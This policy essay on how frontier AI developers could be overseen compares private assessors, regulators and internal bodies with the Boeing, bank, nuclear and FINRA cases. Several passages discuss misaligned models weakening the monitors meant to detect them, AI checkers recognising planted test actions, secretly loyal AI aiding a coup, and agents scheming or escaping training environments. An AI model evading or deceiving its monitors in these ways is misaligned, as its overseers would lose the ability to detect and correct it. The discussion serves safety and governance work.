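But if the developer chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor has a conflict of interest too. An assessor with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if a strict report drove one away, while a lenient report would hurt it only if something went wrong. Competition could make this worse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours a network of competing private evaluators but acknowledges that developers might seek out the most lenient ones, which might lower standards.

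Thomas would stop developers from paying assessors directly and proposes a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Every frontier developer would have to follow the body's rules. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund it, which would reduce any one developer's financial influence over it. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. Thomas expects developers to want strict inspection of their rivals, although they may share an interest in weak rules for everyone. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, among supporters of a FINRA for AI.

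The American Constitution limits how much power a private body overseeing AI developers could hold. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may use private bodies in regulation only if they remain subordinate to a public agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court rejected a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that bound smaller producers. Four years later, the Court accepted a revised law under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In 2025 it upheld a similar arrangement for a telecommunications fund, and held that an agency's approval is enough "regardless of how freely given".

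An AI assessor that advised an agency to hold a release would probably be lawful, even if the agency always agreed. The law is less clear on an assessor that could stop the release on its own authority. Federal appeals courts disagree about a private horse-racing authority that can investigate and fine people before the Federal Trade Commission reviews its decisions. The Fifth Circuit ruled that such late review was insufficient, partly because penalties normally take effect at once and people may settle before the commission intervenes. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law against a general challenge because the commission can review penalties and could write rules restricting the authority's investigations. As of 8 September 2026, the Supreme Court had not decided whether to hear the cases.

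Volokh (2024) doubts that any separate rule against private delegation exists. On this account, several doctrines govern whether Congress may give a power away, whether the recipient may exercise it, or whether its use would be unjust, but none forbids private recipients as such. This view would leave more room for private assessors, but Congress could not safely design an AI regulator around it while an appeals court applies the opposite view. Agreements among developers are also limited by antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies as the central constraint on private governance, since competitors who agree to hold back products may be violating it.

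As models become more dangerous, assessors need stronger and faster powers, but stronger powers require more public supervision. The Cato Institute points out that this supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that supporters of self-regulation hope to avoid. The institute would leave testing and standard-setting to private bodies, while a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to suspend a model. Even prompt review may be too slow for a fault that someone has to stop within minutes. A developer could give an assessor emergency stop power by contract, since the legal limits on delegation apply only to powers the government hands over, but the developer could later decline to renew the contract.

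### The state

A government agency can bind a developer that doesn't want oversight, and can act before harm occurs. It can therefore block the $1,000 billion gamble even though the developer could never pay for the damage. Shavell cautions that safety regulation works only as well as the regulator can design it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a shortage of technical expertise in government. An agency that cannot interpret a test result may approve a dangerous model, block a safe one, or accept the developer's explanation.

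A regulator that relies on the developer's explanations can be captured, meaning it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Industry can also shape the rules about whom to regulate. Thomas notes that the definition of a frontier developer would determine who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so established companies would want a definition that favours them. The proposal therefore makes the public supervisor, rather than the industry body, responsible for the definition.

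Strong agencies can also coerce companies for reasons unrelated to safety. ARI claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria, and without knowing the criteria, a developer cannot tell whether it needs to fix a fault or please an official. Making the agency independent of the president now offers less protection because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 against laws that protect the heads of independent agencies (Somin 2026, *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*). Thomas concludes that any agency supervising AI will be subject to political control, and relies on the private body's board for independence. A company could still adopt Caputo's protections for its own safety staff, because the decision concerns government agencies.

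Clear procedures could reduce arbitrary orders. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set deadlines for agency review, decide in advance whether a model may stay available during an appeal, and send disputes to a designated court. These measures would not give the agency more expertise. As models become more capable, a mistaken approval could do more harm, and withholding approval would become a more effective way to put political pressure on companies.

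### Regulating the company instead of the model

A government with little expertise also has to choose what to oversee. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity-based regulation, which places duties on a company because of its own characteristics. Their example covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The usual alternative applies duties to particular models, according to the amount of computation used to train them.

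Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training computation is becoming a poor guide to capability. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. By then, OpenAI had begun releasing models that reason at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computation used to produce artificial training data. Rules triggered by dangerous behaviour itself would give developers a reason not to look for that behaviour.

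Entity-based regulation also covers dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. It might combine a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker model that has it. Because the duties always apply to the company, they can cover internal deployment before a model is released. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular disclosures, with extra ones for major decisions. The law could also require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, so that the company could not abolish that part of its internal oversight when it became inconvenient.

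Thomas prefers to start with a trigger based on the model. The proposed self-regulatory body would initially include any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, and its supervisor would eventually replace this threshold with a capability test. Such a test might track danger more closely than spending does, but the supervisor would have to solve the measurement problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid.

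A developer could try to evade a $1 billion spending threshold by dividing $1.2 billion of research equally among three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious among so few frontier developers. The spread of dangerous capabilities to cheaper models is a harder problem. If a company could spend $50 million on a model that helped people build biological weapons, the threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for companies behind the frontier. Their approach is most useful for risks that appear first at the largest developers, and it becomes less useful once smaller companies' models pose the same risks.

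### AI systems that check other AI systems

Neither companies nor governments can employ enough people to review everything that tens of thousands of AI agents do. AI checkers could examine every action and respond within seconds.

Adding checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a checker misses one harmful action in 100. A second checker that errs independently would reduce the misses to one in 10,000, and a third would reduce them to one in a million. But suppose half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Two checkers would then miss about one harmful action in 200, and adding the third would barely change that.

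Checkers from different developers might share fewer blind spots, but a company may be unwilling to show its internal work to a competitor's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more serious possibility that a developer unknowingly uses a misaligned model to build other models or monitor its security. That model could then weaken the systems that should detect its misalignment.

One AI system can check another, but then someone has to check the checker, so eventually people have to do some of the checking. They cannot repeat all of a checker's work, but they can test it by planting harmful actions among those it reviews. If they plant 300 and the checker catches every one, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar actions. They learn little about kinds of harm that nobody thought to include, and a capable checker might recognise the planted actions and behave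 differently on real ones.

A wrong stop is also easier to notice than a wrong approval. People are likely to complain when a checker stops their harmless job, but they may have no reason to look again when it approves a harmful one. This is a reason to let AI systems pause work while a person decides whether to restart it, and not to let them approve a release or relax a limit on their own. As agents become more capable, they will do more work that needs checking, so reliance on AI checkers will probably grow. People will also find it harder to test the checkers by planting realistic faults and judging their answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether checkers improve fast enough to compensate.

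### The danger of central control

A single authority over all advanced AI could avoid gaps between different overseers, but it would also hold a dangerous amount of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could help a small group take control of a country. People attempting a coup have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems able to replace them would remove this obstacle. The danger is greater if the systems are loyal to one leader, whether openly or through secret training, or if one group has exclusive access to the most capable models. That group could lead a government or an AI company, so the argument counts against unchecked control by either.

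An agency that can only stop an AI model cannot use it against anyone, so the power to stop models is less dangerous in this respect than the power to direct them. But an agency could use this power selectively to create exclusive access, for example by keeping a model from the public and rival companies while the government continued to use it. A law that gives an agency this power would therefore also need to restrict the government's use of models the agency has withheld.

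Dividing power would make such abuse harder. Any one of several bodies could be allowed to stop a system, while changing whom it obeys would require more than one of them to agree. But mistaken refusals add up. If four bodies each independently refuse 5% of good releases by mistake, together they will block about 19% of them. That may be too much for routine updates but acceptable for a few exceptional decisions, such as giving one agency or executive sole access to an unreleased model. As AI systems replace more of the people who could refuse an order, more decisions about internal deployment should need a second body's approval.

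## Evidence from industries that delegated safety oversight

Regulators in several older industries leave much of the safety checking to the companies they regulate, often because they cannot keep up with the amount or complexity of the work. Aircraft makers check many of their own designs, large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, nuclear plants test their own equipment, and stockbrokers pay for the body that disciplines them. Each arrangement has failed at least once, and official investigators have examined the failures in detail.

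### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

A new aircraft model cannot enter service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design. For more than 50 years, the agency has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. These representatives act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays and supervises them. The FAA used to approve each one. Under a programme it created in 2005, companies chose them without its agreement, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2011).

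A panel that the transportation secretary appointed to review the FAA's aircraft certification process cited both the volume and the complexity of the work as reasons for delegating it (*Official Report of the Special Committee*, 2020). From 2013 to 2017, the FAA issued 4,173 approvals for modifications to existing designs, on top of its other work. Its staff also tend to lose touch with new technology once they leave industry. The panel expected that without delegation, the FAA would build up a backlog and hold back new designs.

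The FAA meant to delegate routine checks and keep the new or safety-critical ones, but it delegated more of the certification work on Boeing's 737 MAX as the project went on. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The Special Committee counted certification plans instead of tasks and reports that 35 of 93 were delegated at the start. It considers the later increase typical of a large project, in which the regulator delegates more as it grows comfortable with the design.

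The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. MCAS was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and a fault in a single sensor could trigger it. It contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, although the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process.

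The FAA had few people to check the delegated work. Its Boeing office had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015) reported that in fiscal year 2014, the FAA checked on only 4% of the people at suppliers who did certification work on its behalf. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing its staff warned that it was replacing early checks with later audits. They expected the FAA to miss unsafe features, or to find them only after many aircraft were carrying passengers.

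Boeing's representatives were also in a weak position. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". Sometimes the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to a passage of the 2021 audit quoted by World of Aviation. The House Committee found several cases in which representatives raised a safety concern within Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

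Investigators disagree about how much blame delegation deserves. The House Committee's Democratic staff called the regulatory system fundamentally flawed in their report. The Special Committee called the certification system effective, and pointed out that the fatality rate on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. The 2019 figure excludes both MAX crashes, which happened that fiscal year, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. The long decline is still good evidence that extensive delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but it is weak evidence of how well the FAA could catch a serious mistake in a new system, which is where delegation failed.

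Congress encouraged more delegation in October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash. In December 2020, it removed an instruction to "delegate fully" certain functions to companies, according to notes to the U.S. Code. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new representative an aircraft designer selects. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* reports that the law also bans companies from putting undue pressure on representatives or giving them work that conflicts with their certification duties. The FAA (2022) also planned to assign its own advisers to the representatives.

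The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated. According to HSToday, when the agency recertified the 737 MAX in November 2020, it decided for itself whether the design changes met the rules. It also revoked Boeing's authority to issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft because of production faults.

These changes did not solve Boeing's problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, about two months after Boeing delivered the aircraft (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024). This was a production failure, whereas much of the 2020 law concerned design approval. But the Senate Commerce Committee also cites the inspector general, an expert panel and a whistleblower investigation, which all continued to report undue pressure on representatives. Banning such pressure was evidently not enough to end it while the company still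 paid and promoted these representatives.

### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. International standards set the minimum as a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. The Basel II standard of 2004 let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate the risks behind these weights, mainly because those risks were complex. The previous standard gave nearly all company loans the same weight regardless of the borrower's finances, and banks knew their borrowers better than supervisors did. But a bank needs less capital if its model produces lower weights, so it has a reason to prefer an optimistic model.

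Supervisors tested the models by asking 32 large banks to assess the same governments, banks and companies. The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors and central banks that writes the standards, published the results in *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). It expressed the differences through the capital ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and uses its own models to calculate risk-weighted assets of $100 billion, which gives a capital ratio of 10%. If the median bank's risk weights raised that total to $125 billion, the ratio would fall to 8%. At the extremes, banks' ratios would have changed by about two percentage points, up or down. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would have stayed within one percentage point of 10%. These figures are rough because they assume each bank treats its other loans to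 governments, banks and companies as it treated those in the exercise.

Banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky each one was. They differed most over governments, which default so rarely that there is little data to test a model against. In a separate exercise on trading, the Basel Committee found that banks' estimates typically diverged more as positions became more complex. The assets for which supervisors had the strongest reason to rely on banks' expertise were therefore among those the banks agreed on least.

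The exercises do not prove that banks manipulated their models. National supervisors applied the rules differently, and up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average credit-risk weights came from differences in what they owned. But a supervisor who saw only one bank's calculation could not have known whether the result was unusual. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016), a second study of loans, collected data from 35 banks. It found that some estimates "lack empirical support", Investment Executive reported.

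In December 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the supervisors' standard formulas would give. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's own models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. The floor limits what a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, without requiring supervisors to prove that the model is wrong. But it doesn't make the models more accurate, and a bank whose loans really are unusually safe must hold more capital than it needs.

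### Inspectors who work at the plant

American nuclear operators do most of their own safety testing, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own staff at the plants. It began stationing these resident inspectors in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC wanted to see how a plant ran from day to day, which it could not learn from paperwork and occasional visits. This lack of information was a bigger reason for the programme than growth in the number of reactors.

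Federal rules give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspectors an office at the nuclear plant and the same immediate access as its employees. The operator may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors generally stay at one plant for at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Operators' fees cover much of the NRC's budget, but Congress sets that budget, and operators cannot choose or dismiss inspectors.

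Continuous access did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel at the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. Resident inspectors were at the plant while the damage developed. In late 2001, NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the reactor for inspection by the end of the year, but agreed to let it run until February. The NRC later required closer inspections of the same part at similar reactors. Resident inspectors could have seen more of the warning signs than any visitor, but somebody still had to recognise what the signs meant and act despite the cost of a shutdown.

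### An industry body under a public regulator

American securities regulation relies on a private body because there were too many firms for the government to inspect directly. In 1938, Congress allowed associations of brokers to police their own members, partly to avoid greatly expanding the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has done most of this work since 2007, and both Thomas and Google have proposed a similar body for AI. Most firms that trade securities for the public must join FINRA and pay its fees, so they cannot choose a more lenient inspector. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can limit its powers or end its registration.

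FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering the fraud that collapsed in December 2008. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA regarded as outside its authority. The SEC had authority over that business and had received detailed warnings, but its investigations missed the fraud too. In 2009, FINRA set up an office dedicated to detecting fraud.

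The Madoff case weakens the assumption that a public supervisor will catch whatever a private body misses. It also shows the danger of defining the private body's job too narrowly. For example, an AI assessor with authority only over released products might leave a developer's internal agents to a public agency that lacks the skill to examine them.

### When delegation held

Four industries are too few to show how often delegation works, and inquiries focus on the cases where it failed. Still, the failures and repairs have enough in common to suggest some conditions for delegating safely.

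A public body has to be able to redo at least enough of the work to catch a wrong answer. The FAA did this when it recertified the 737 MAX, but only for one model, after two crashes, while the aircraft was grounded. Bank supervisors have less to do because they can check a bank's model against a figure from the standard formulas, without rebuilding the model. A resident inspector can watch a test instead of repeating it. In each case, the regulator has evidence that does not depend entirely on the company's account.

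The people who check a company's safety also need protection from that company. Boeing's representatives had formal authority from the FAA, but their careers depended on Boeing, and its procedures restricted their direct contact with the agency. Resident inspectors do not have this problem because they work for the regulator. The Federal Reserve, Caputo's model for protecting AI safety teams, has leaders who serve staggered 14-year terms and gets its income from securities it owns. A protected safety team would also need direct contact with whoever can act on its concerns.

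Protecting company staff is not enough if the regulator's own managers yield to industry pressure. According to the House Committee, senior FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour. In a survey, 56% of employees in the FAA's certification service said that too much external influence on the agency was affecting safety.

A regulator must also be able to take delegated power back. The FAA can end a representative's designation at any time and for any reason, but an agency that has delegated 87% of the tasks on a project may not have enough engineers to do them itself, so its threat to withdraw that power is hard to believe. Boeing's power to issue final certificates was easier to withdraw because it was a single, well-defined task. The inspector general urged the FAA to set measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before getting delegated authority back,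 so that the decision would depend less on the company's assurances.

Small fines are a poor substitute for withdrawing delegated authority. Boeing initially paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement over safety and quality violations. Most of those violations dated from a period in which the company earned more than $80 billion in gross profit.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI regulators could not copy the output floor today because they have no standard formula to base it on. Banks and supervisors agree on what a default is and have records of many past ones, but banks' estimates still differed most where defaults were rare. There is much less data on whether an AI agent will sabotage its developer's systems, and developers do not agree on how to measure the risk. A regulator could still ask several assessors to test the same model, as the Basel Committee asked banks to rate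 the same borrowers. This would show whether the assessors disagree, but not which of them is right.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. The FAA typically takes five to eight years to approve an aircraft type, and the MAX took five. Major AI releases are months apart, and developers can make smaller changes every week. A company would replace its model several times before a regulator could redo one assessment to the FAA's standard.

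The MAX shows the risk of reviewing only what has changed, even though doing so would save time. Boeing sought approval for it as an amended version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so the review concentrated on the changed parts and whatever they affected. An international team of aviation authorities later warned that seemingly small changes can affect the whole aircraft and its crew. Experts interviewed by the Special Committee thought that an entirely new certification would not have made the MAX safer, although the committee itself wanted more attention to how changes interact. The problem is harder for AI because nobody can yet list which of a model's behaviours further training will leave unchanged, as an engineer usually can for the parts of an aircraft that gets a new engine.

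Approval before release also comes too late to prevent harm that an AI model causes during testing or internal deployment. This matters less for aircraft. During an early MAX test flight in 2016, the pilot accidentally shut off fuel to an engine because of a badly designed switch. The aircraft landed safely, and no passengers were at risk because it was not yet in service. Stix and colleagues expect that AI companies may use some of their most advanced models only internally, and those models would never go through a release review. They find closer parallels in the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which can restrict who handles a substance, and how, before it is sold.

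Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are a better model for this stage than aircraft certification, because they watch a plant while it operates instead of approving a finished design. Embedded assessors in AI companies have a similar role, but the law requires nuclear operators to admit their inspectors, and the operators cannot end the arrangement.

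## Designs proposed for oversight inside AI companies

An AI developer that wanted to avoid the failures at Boeing or Davis-Besse would have to decide who tests its models, who checks the testers, who makes the final decision and who can dismiss any of these people. Researchers have proposed several designs, most borrowed from banks, government agencies and industries where accidents can kill people.

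### The three lines model

The three lines model makes managers responsible for the risks of their own work and has two other groups check them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* describes how an AI company could set it up, with research leads and product managers as the first line, under the executive in charge of research or products. A research lead who wants to build a new agent would have to work out what could go wrong and put safeguards in place, rather than leave this to a safety team. The paper advises against splitting the top responsibility between two executives, because each might then feel less responsible.

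The second line would be risk managers and lawyers, usually under a chief risk officer. Whether people belong to this line depends on their powers. Lawyers who only give opinions on a release are in the second line, but lawyers who are responsible for its legal compliance are in the first. By the same logic, a safety team with a veto over launches shares responsibility for them, so someone else has to check how it uses the veto.

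Internal audit is the third line, led by the chief audit executive. The chief risk officer would tell the chief executive and the board's risk committee how dangerous an agent is, and the chief audit executive would tell the board's audit committee how far to trust that report. For example, the risk officer might report that the agent passed every test, and the audit executive might add that none of the tests lasted more than an hour.

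Many companies outside AI use the three lines of defense model. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation had adopted it. But *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Critics say the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it, and that each line may assume another will catch a problem. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. This is weak evidence of safety, since the survey measured managers' beliefs about their own units.

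### Internal audit

Schuett argues that AI developers need internal auditors partly because they have promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate. A pause is very expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. An auditor could attend their meetings, interview them and compare what they did with what the company's safety framework requires. Auditors could also ask why the company left a dangerous ability out of its tests, since the people who build a model often run many of the tests on it.

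Auditors could also protect employees who raise concerns. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. The engineer could tell the auditors, who would take the concern to the directors without going through management or revealing sensitive details outside the company.

In this design, internal auditors could not stop a release themselves, but they could delay one by persuading the board to act. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks an audit would plausibly have found flaws in the company's methods, and that repeating the assessment could have added weeks or months. Managers might resent such delays and find informal ways to influence the auditors. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so a developer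 would also have to train some.

Gomez and colleagues turn this general case into a set of choices about what to audit, how often, with what information and with which staff. Their three levels of audit would ask different questions about a coding agent:

| Level | Example of a question | Main evidence | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the agent reliably refuse to write malicious software? | Test methods and results, sometimes the model itself | Every three to six months where risks are high or changing fast |
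| System | Would the company notice if the agent copied secret files? | Procedures, activity logs, staff interviews | Yearly for stable controls, automated checks for others |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the agent, with the right information? | Policies, board minutes, staff interviews | Yearly |

An audit at only one level can be misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents, but it had failed to fix known weaknesses in its software. An audit of governance alone might have found nothing wrong. An audit of an AI company's systems can show whether staff would notice someone getting past a model's safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed.

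Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year, which is slow for an AI developer. Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries, because each can take several weeks and keeps safety staff from their other work. Gomez and colleagues also suggest rapid reviews of a single urgent question, which take six to eight weeks. That is about 40% to 50% of the roughly 110 days between major releases, so auditors would often have to start while the model was still changing. Automated checks are faster, but they also need to be audited.

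An AI developer's internal auditors can be employees or an outside firm. Employees know the company well and can examine secret material without taking it outside. But outsiders may not trust a company to check itself, and auditors recruited from the safety team might have to judge their own safeguards. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it has to receive more sensitive information and may want to sell the developer other services. A company can change who does its audits as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later split the work between employees and outsiders, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

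Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement in which an employee serves as chief audit executive and brings in outside specialists. The executive could keep the most sensitive evidence, such as the files that make up the model, and give the specialists only what they need. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's analysis of sabotage risks, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. Relying on answers keeps secrets safer, but the outsiders' conclusions depend on the honesty of the people who answer.

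Developers can also give outsiders direct but limited access. Apollo Research, for example, could read the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models for a fixed period and at a restricted rate. If auditors cannot see technical evidence even under such conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose that they tell the board they can offer only limited assurance. The directors would then know that a favourable report did not cover the model itself.

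### A board that controls internal deployment

Auditors mostly check decisions that other people make. Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies to decide whether a developer's own staff may use an advanced model. The Internal Deployment Team would consist of the company's own technical and governance experts. A separate, more independent group, the Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would make the final decision.

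The team would first test the model for dangerous abilities, including scheming (secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). The team would then apply the safeguards the company's safety framework required and report the results to the overseeing board. The board could ask for more tests or consult outside experts before deciding. If the board approved the model, it would write a policy on who could use it and for what before the team gave anyone access. The team would keep testing the model afterwards, and the board could review staff use as often as daily.

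This policy would cover both the people and the AI systems that use the model. It might give security researchers full access and sales staff little or none. It could also limit how much critical code the model may write on its own, and software could automatically lock out anyone who broke the rules. The company would restrict a model more heavily only if tests showed it had reached a preset danger level, so most harmless models would pass through quickly.

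The overseeing board could stop a model earlier than any body that only reviews public releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already applies the company's risk process to some internal deployments, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. The two-body design goes further by taking the decision away from management. But its oversight begins after the company has trained the model, so it would not prevent harm during training.

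Stix and colleagues propose appointing independent experts to the overseeing board, or government officials if a model's abilities threatened national security. They admit that outside members offer little protection if the company can disband the board or overrule it. The board would also depend on a team that tests the model, installs the safeguards and then reports on how well both went. A chief audit executive could reduce this dependence by comparing the team's raw results with its report and telling the board directly about any differences.

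### Protection from dismissal

A chief executive who cannot overrule a safety body may still be able to replace its members. Caputo would therefore give testing teams the protections of an independent government agency. Caputo thinks board committees have not worked well on their own.

Limits on dismissal achieve little if appointments are short. When Caputo wrote in 2024, members of OpenAI's safety advisory group served for one year. A chief executive who chose the members could replace all of them within a year without dismissing anyone, and the group would have little time to gain experience. If four members instead served four-year terms, with one term ending each year, it would take four years to replace them all. But AI changes quickly, and some members' technical knowledge might be out of date before they left.

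The directors would still need the power to remove someone for a serious reason, such as hiding test results. They could require management to state the reason in writing and let the person reply before the directors voted. The separate fund that Caputo proposes for safety staff would have to last for several years, or management could weaken a protected team by cutting its budget. These protections would not require managers to share information with the team, so its right to see test results and activity logs would also need to be in writing.

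### Safety cases for training runs

If a project needs an approved safety case, it cannot start until its managers have convinced reviewers that it is safe enough, whereas with ordinary safety tests, reviewers usually need to find a danger before they can justify stopping a project. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to industries where failures endanger lives.

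Suppose a developer wants to train a coding agent by letting it attempt millions of programming tasks. The main claim of the safety case might be that the agent cannot damage anything outside its test environment during training. Narrower claims, each with evidence, would support it. The evidence might include that security staff tried to escape from the environment and that monitors caught every rule-breaking action the staff planted. The safety case would also list its assumptions, such as that the agent has no internet access and that nobody will change the monitors during the run.

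The agent does not exist in its final form when training starts, so the developer cannot rely only on tests of what it can do. Developers used to justify releases largely by showing that a model could not do serious harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that this argument weakens as models reach higher danger levels. A safety case for training a very capable agent therefore has to rest more on containment and monitoring. It could also require the developer to pause and test the agent at set points, and to stop if the agent has gained an ability the safety case assumed it lacked.

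Approval should also lapse when an assumption turns out to be false. Stix and colleagues want companies to treat any event that invalidates a safety case, or weakens one of its claims, as an incident that triggers an emergency plan. If the coding agent reached the internet, the company would have to stop the run even if the agent had done no harm, because the safety case would no longer hold.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause shows that a developer can hold back an important training run, but OpenAI chose it voluntarily, so it is little evidence of whether reviewers could have imposed it against management's wishes.

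### One decision under the combined design

None of these papers combines all the designs, but the designs are compatible. Suppose 1,000 employees have each given a coding agent ten tasks a day for 100 working days, and the company wants to offer the agent to all 100,000 of its customers. The overseeing board approved the agent for staff, and in this version of the design the board also decides on public release.

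The product manager has to write a new safety case because the old one assumed that trusted employees would use the agent and that the company could monitor everything it did. Customers may include criminals, and the agent will work on computers the company cannot see. The deployment team therefore tests the agent against deliberate misuse. The chief audit executive checks that the team ran these tests and that its report includes every fault employees noticed.

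| Body | What it sees | What it may stop | Who may overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product managers | Customer demand and reported faults | Their own launch | Senior executives |
| Deployment team | All test results and records of staff use | The launch until the overseeing board decides, and a running agent in an emergency | The overseeing board |
| Chief audit executive | Anything the other bodies saw, plus staff interviews | Nothing directly | Nobody may change the report, but directors decide how to respond |
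| Overseeing board | The safety case and both reports | The launch, and any later use | The directors, with written reasons |
| Directors | Everything the overseeing board saw | Anything the company does | Courts or regulators, where the law allows |

The chief executive can argue for the launch but cannot order it after the overseeing board has refused. Letting the directors make the final decision is a compromise. They remain legally responsible for the company, so they may be unwilling to give up that power, but they could also use it to push through a profitable release. Requiring them to give written reasons would at least leave a record for the auditors and any regulator.

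If the agent caused no serious fault in the employees' 1 million tasks, the overseeing board can be about 95% confident that it causes fewer than three serious faults per million tasks. At three per million, the agent would cause three faults in 100 working days among employees. It would cause three every day among 100,000 customers who also gave it ten tasks a day each, and 30 a day among 1 million customers. Evidence that was good enough for internal deployment may therefore be far too weak for a large public release, even if customers use the agent exactly as employees did.

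An overseeing board should approve an AI agent for a stated number of users. It could allow 100,000 customers at first and require ten days without a serious fault before any expansion. If each customer gave the agent ten tasks a day, it would complete 10 million tasks in that time, enough to show with about 95% confidence that the rate of serious faults was below 0.3 per million tasks. At 1 million customers, that would mean at most about three serious faults a day. The rule works only if someone notices every serious fault and later customers use the agent in much the same way as the first ones.

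Growth would also increase the deployment team's work. If reviewers spent five minutes on one task in every thousand, checking 100,000 customers' use would take about ten people working eight-hour days, and 1 million customers would take about 100. The person on duty would need permission to return customers to an older version immediately, and the overseeing board would review the decision afterwards. But tenfold growth alone would not be a reason to put government officials on the board, because Stix and colleagues tie that step to what a model can do.

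### Expert support and the lack of trials

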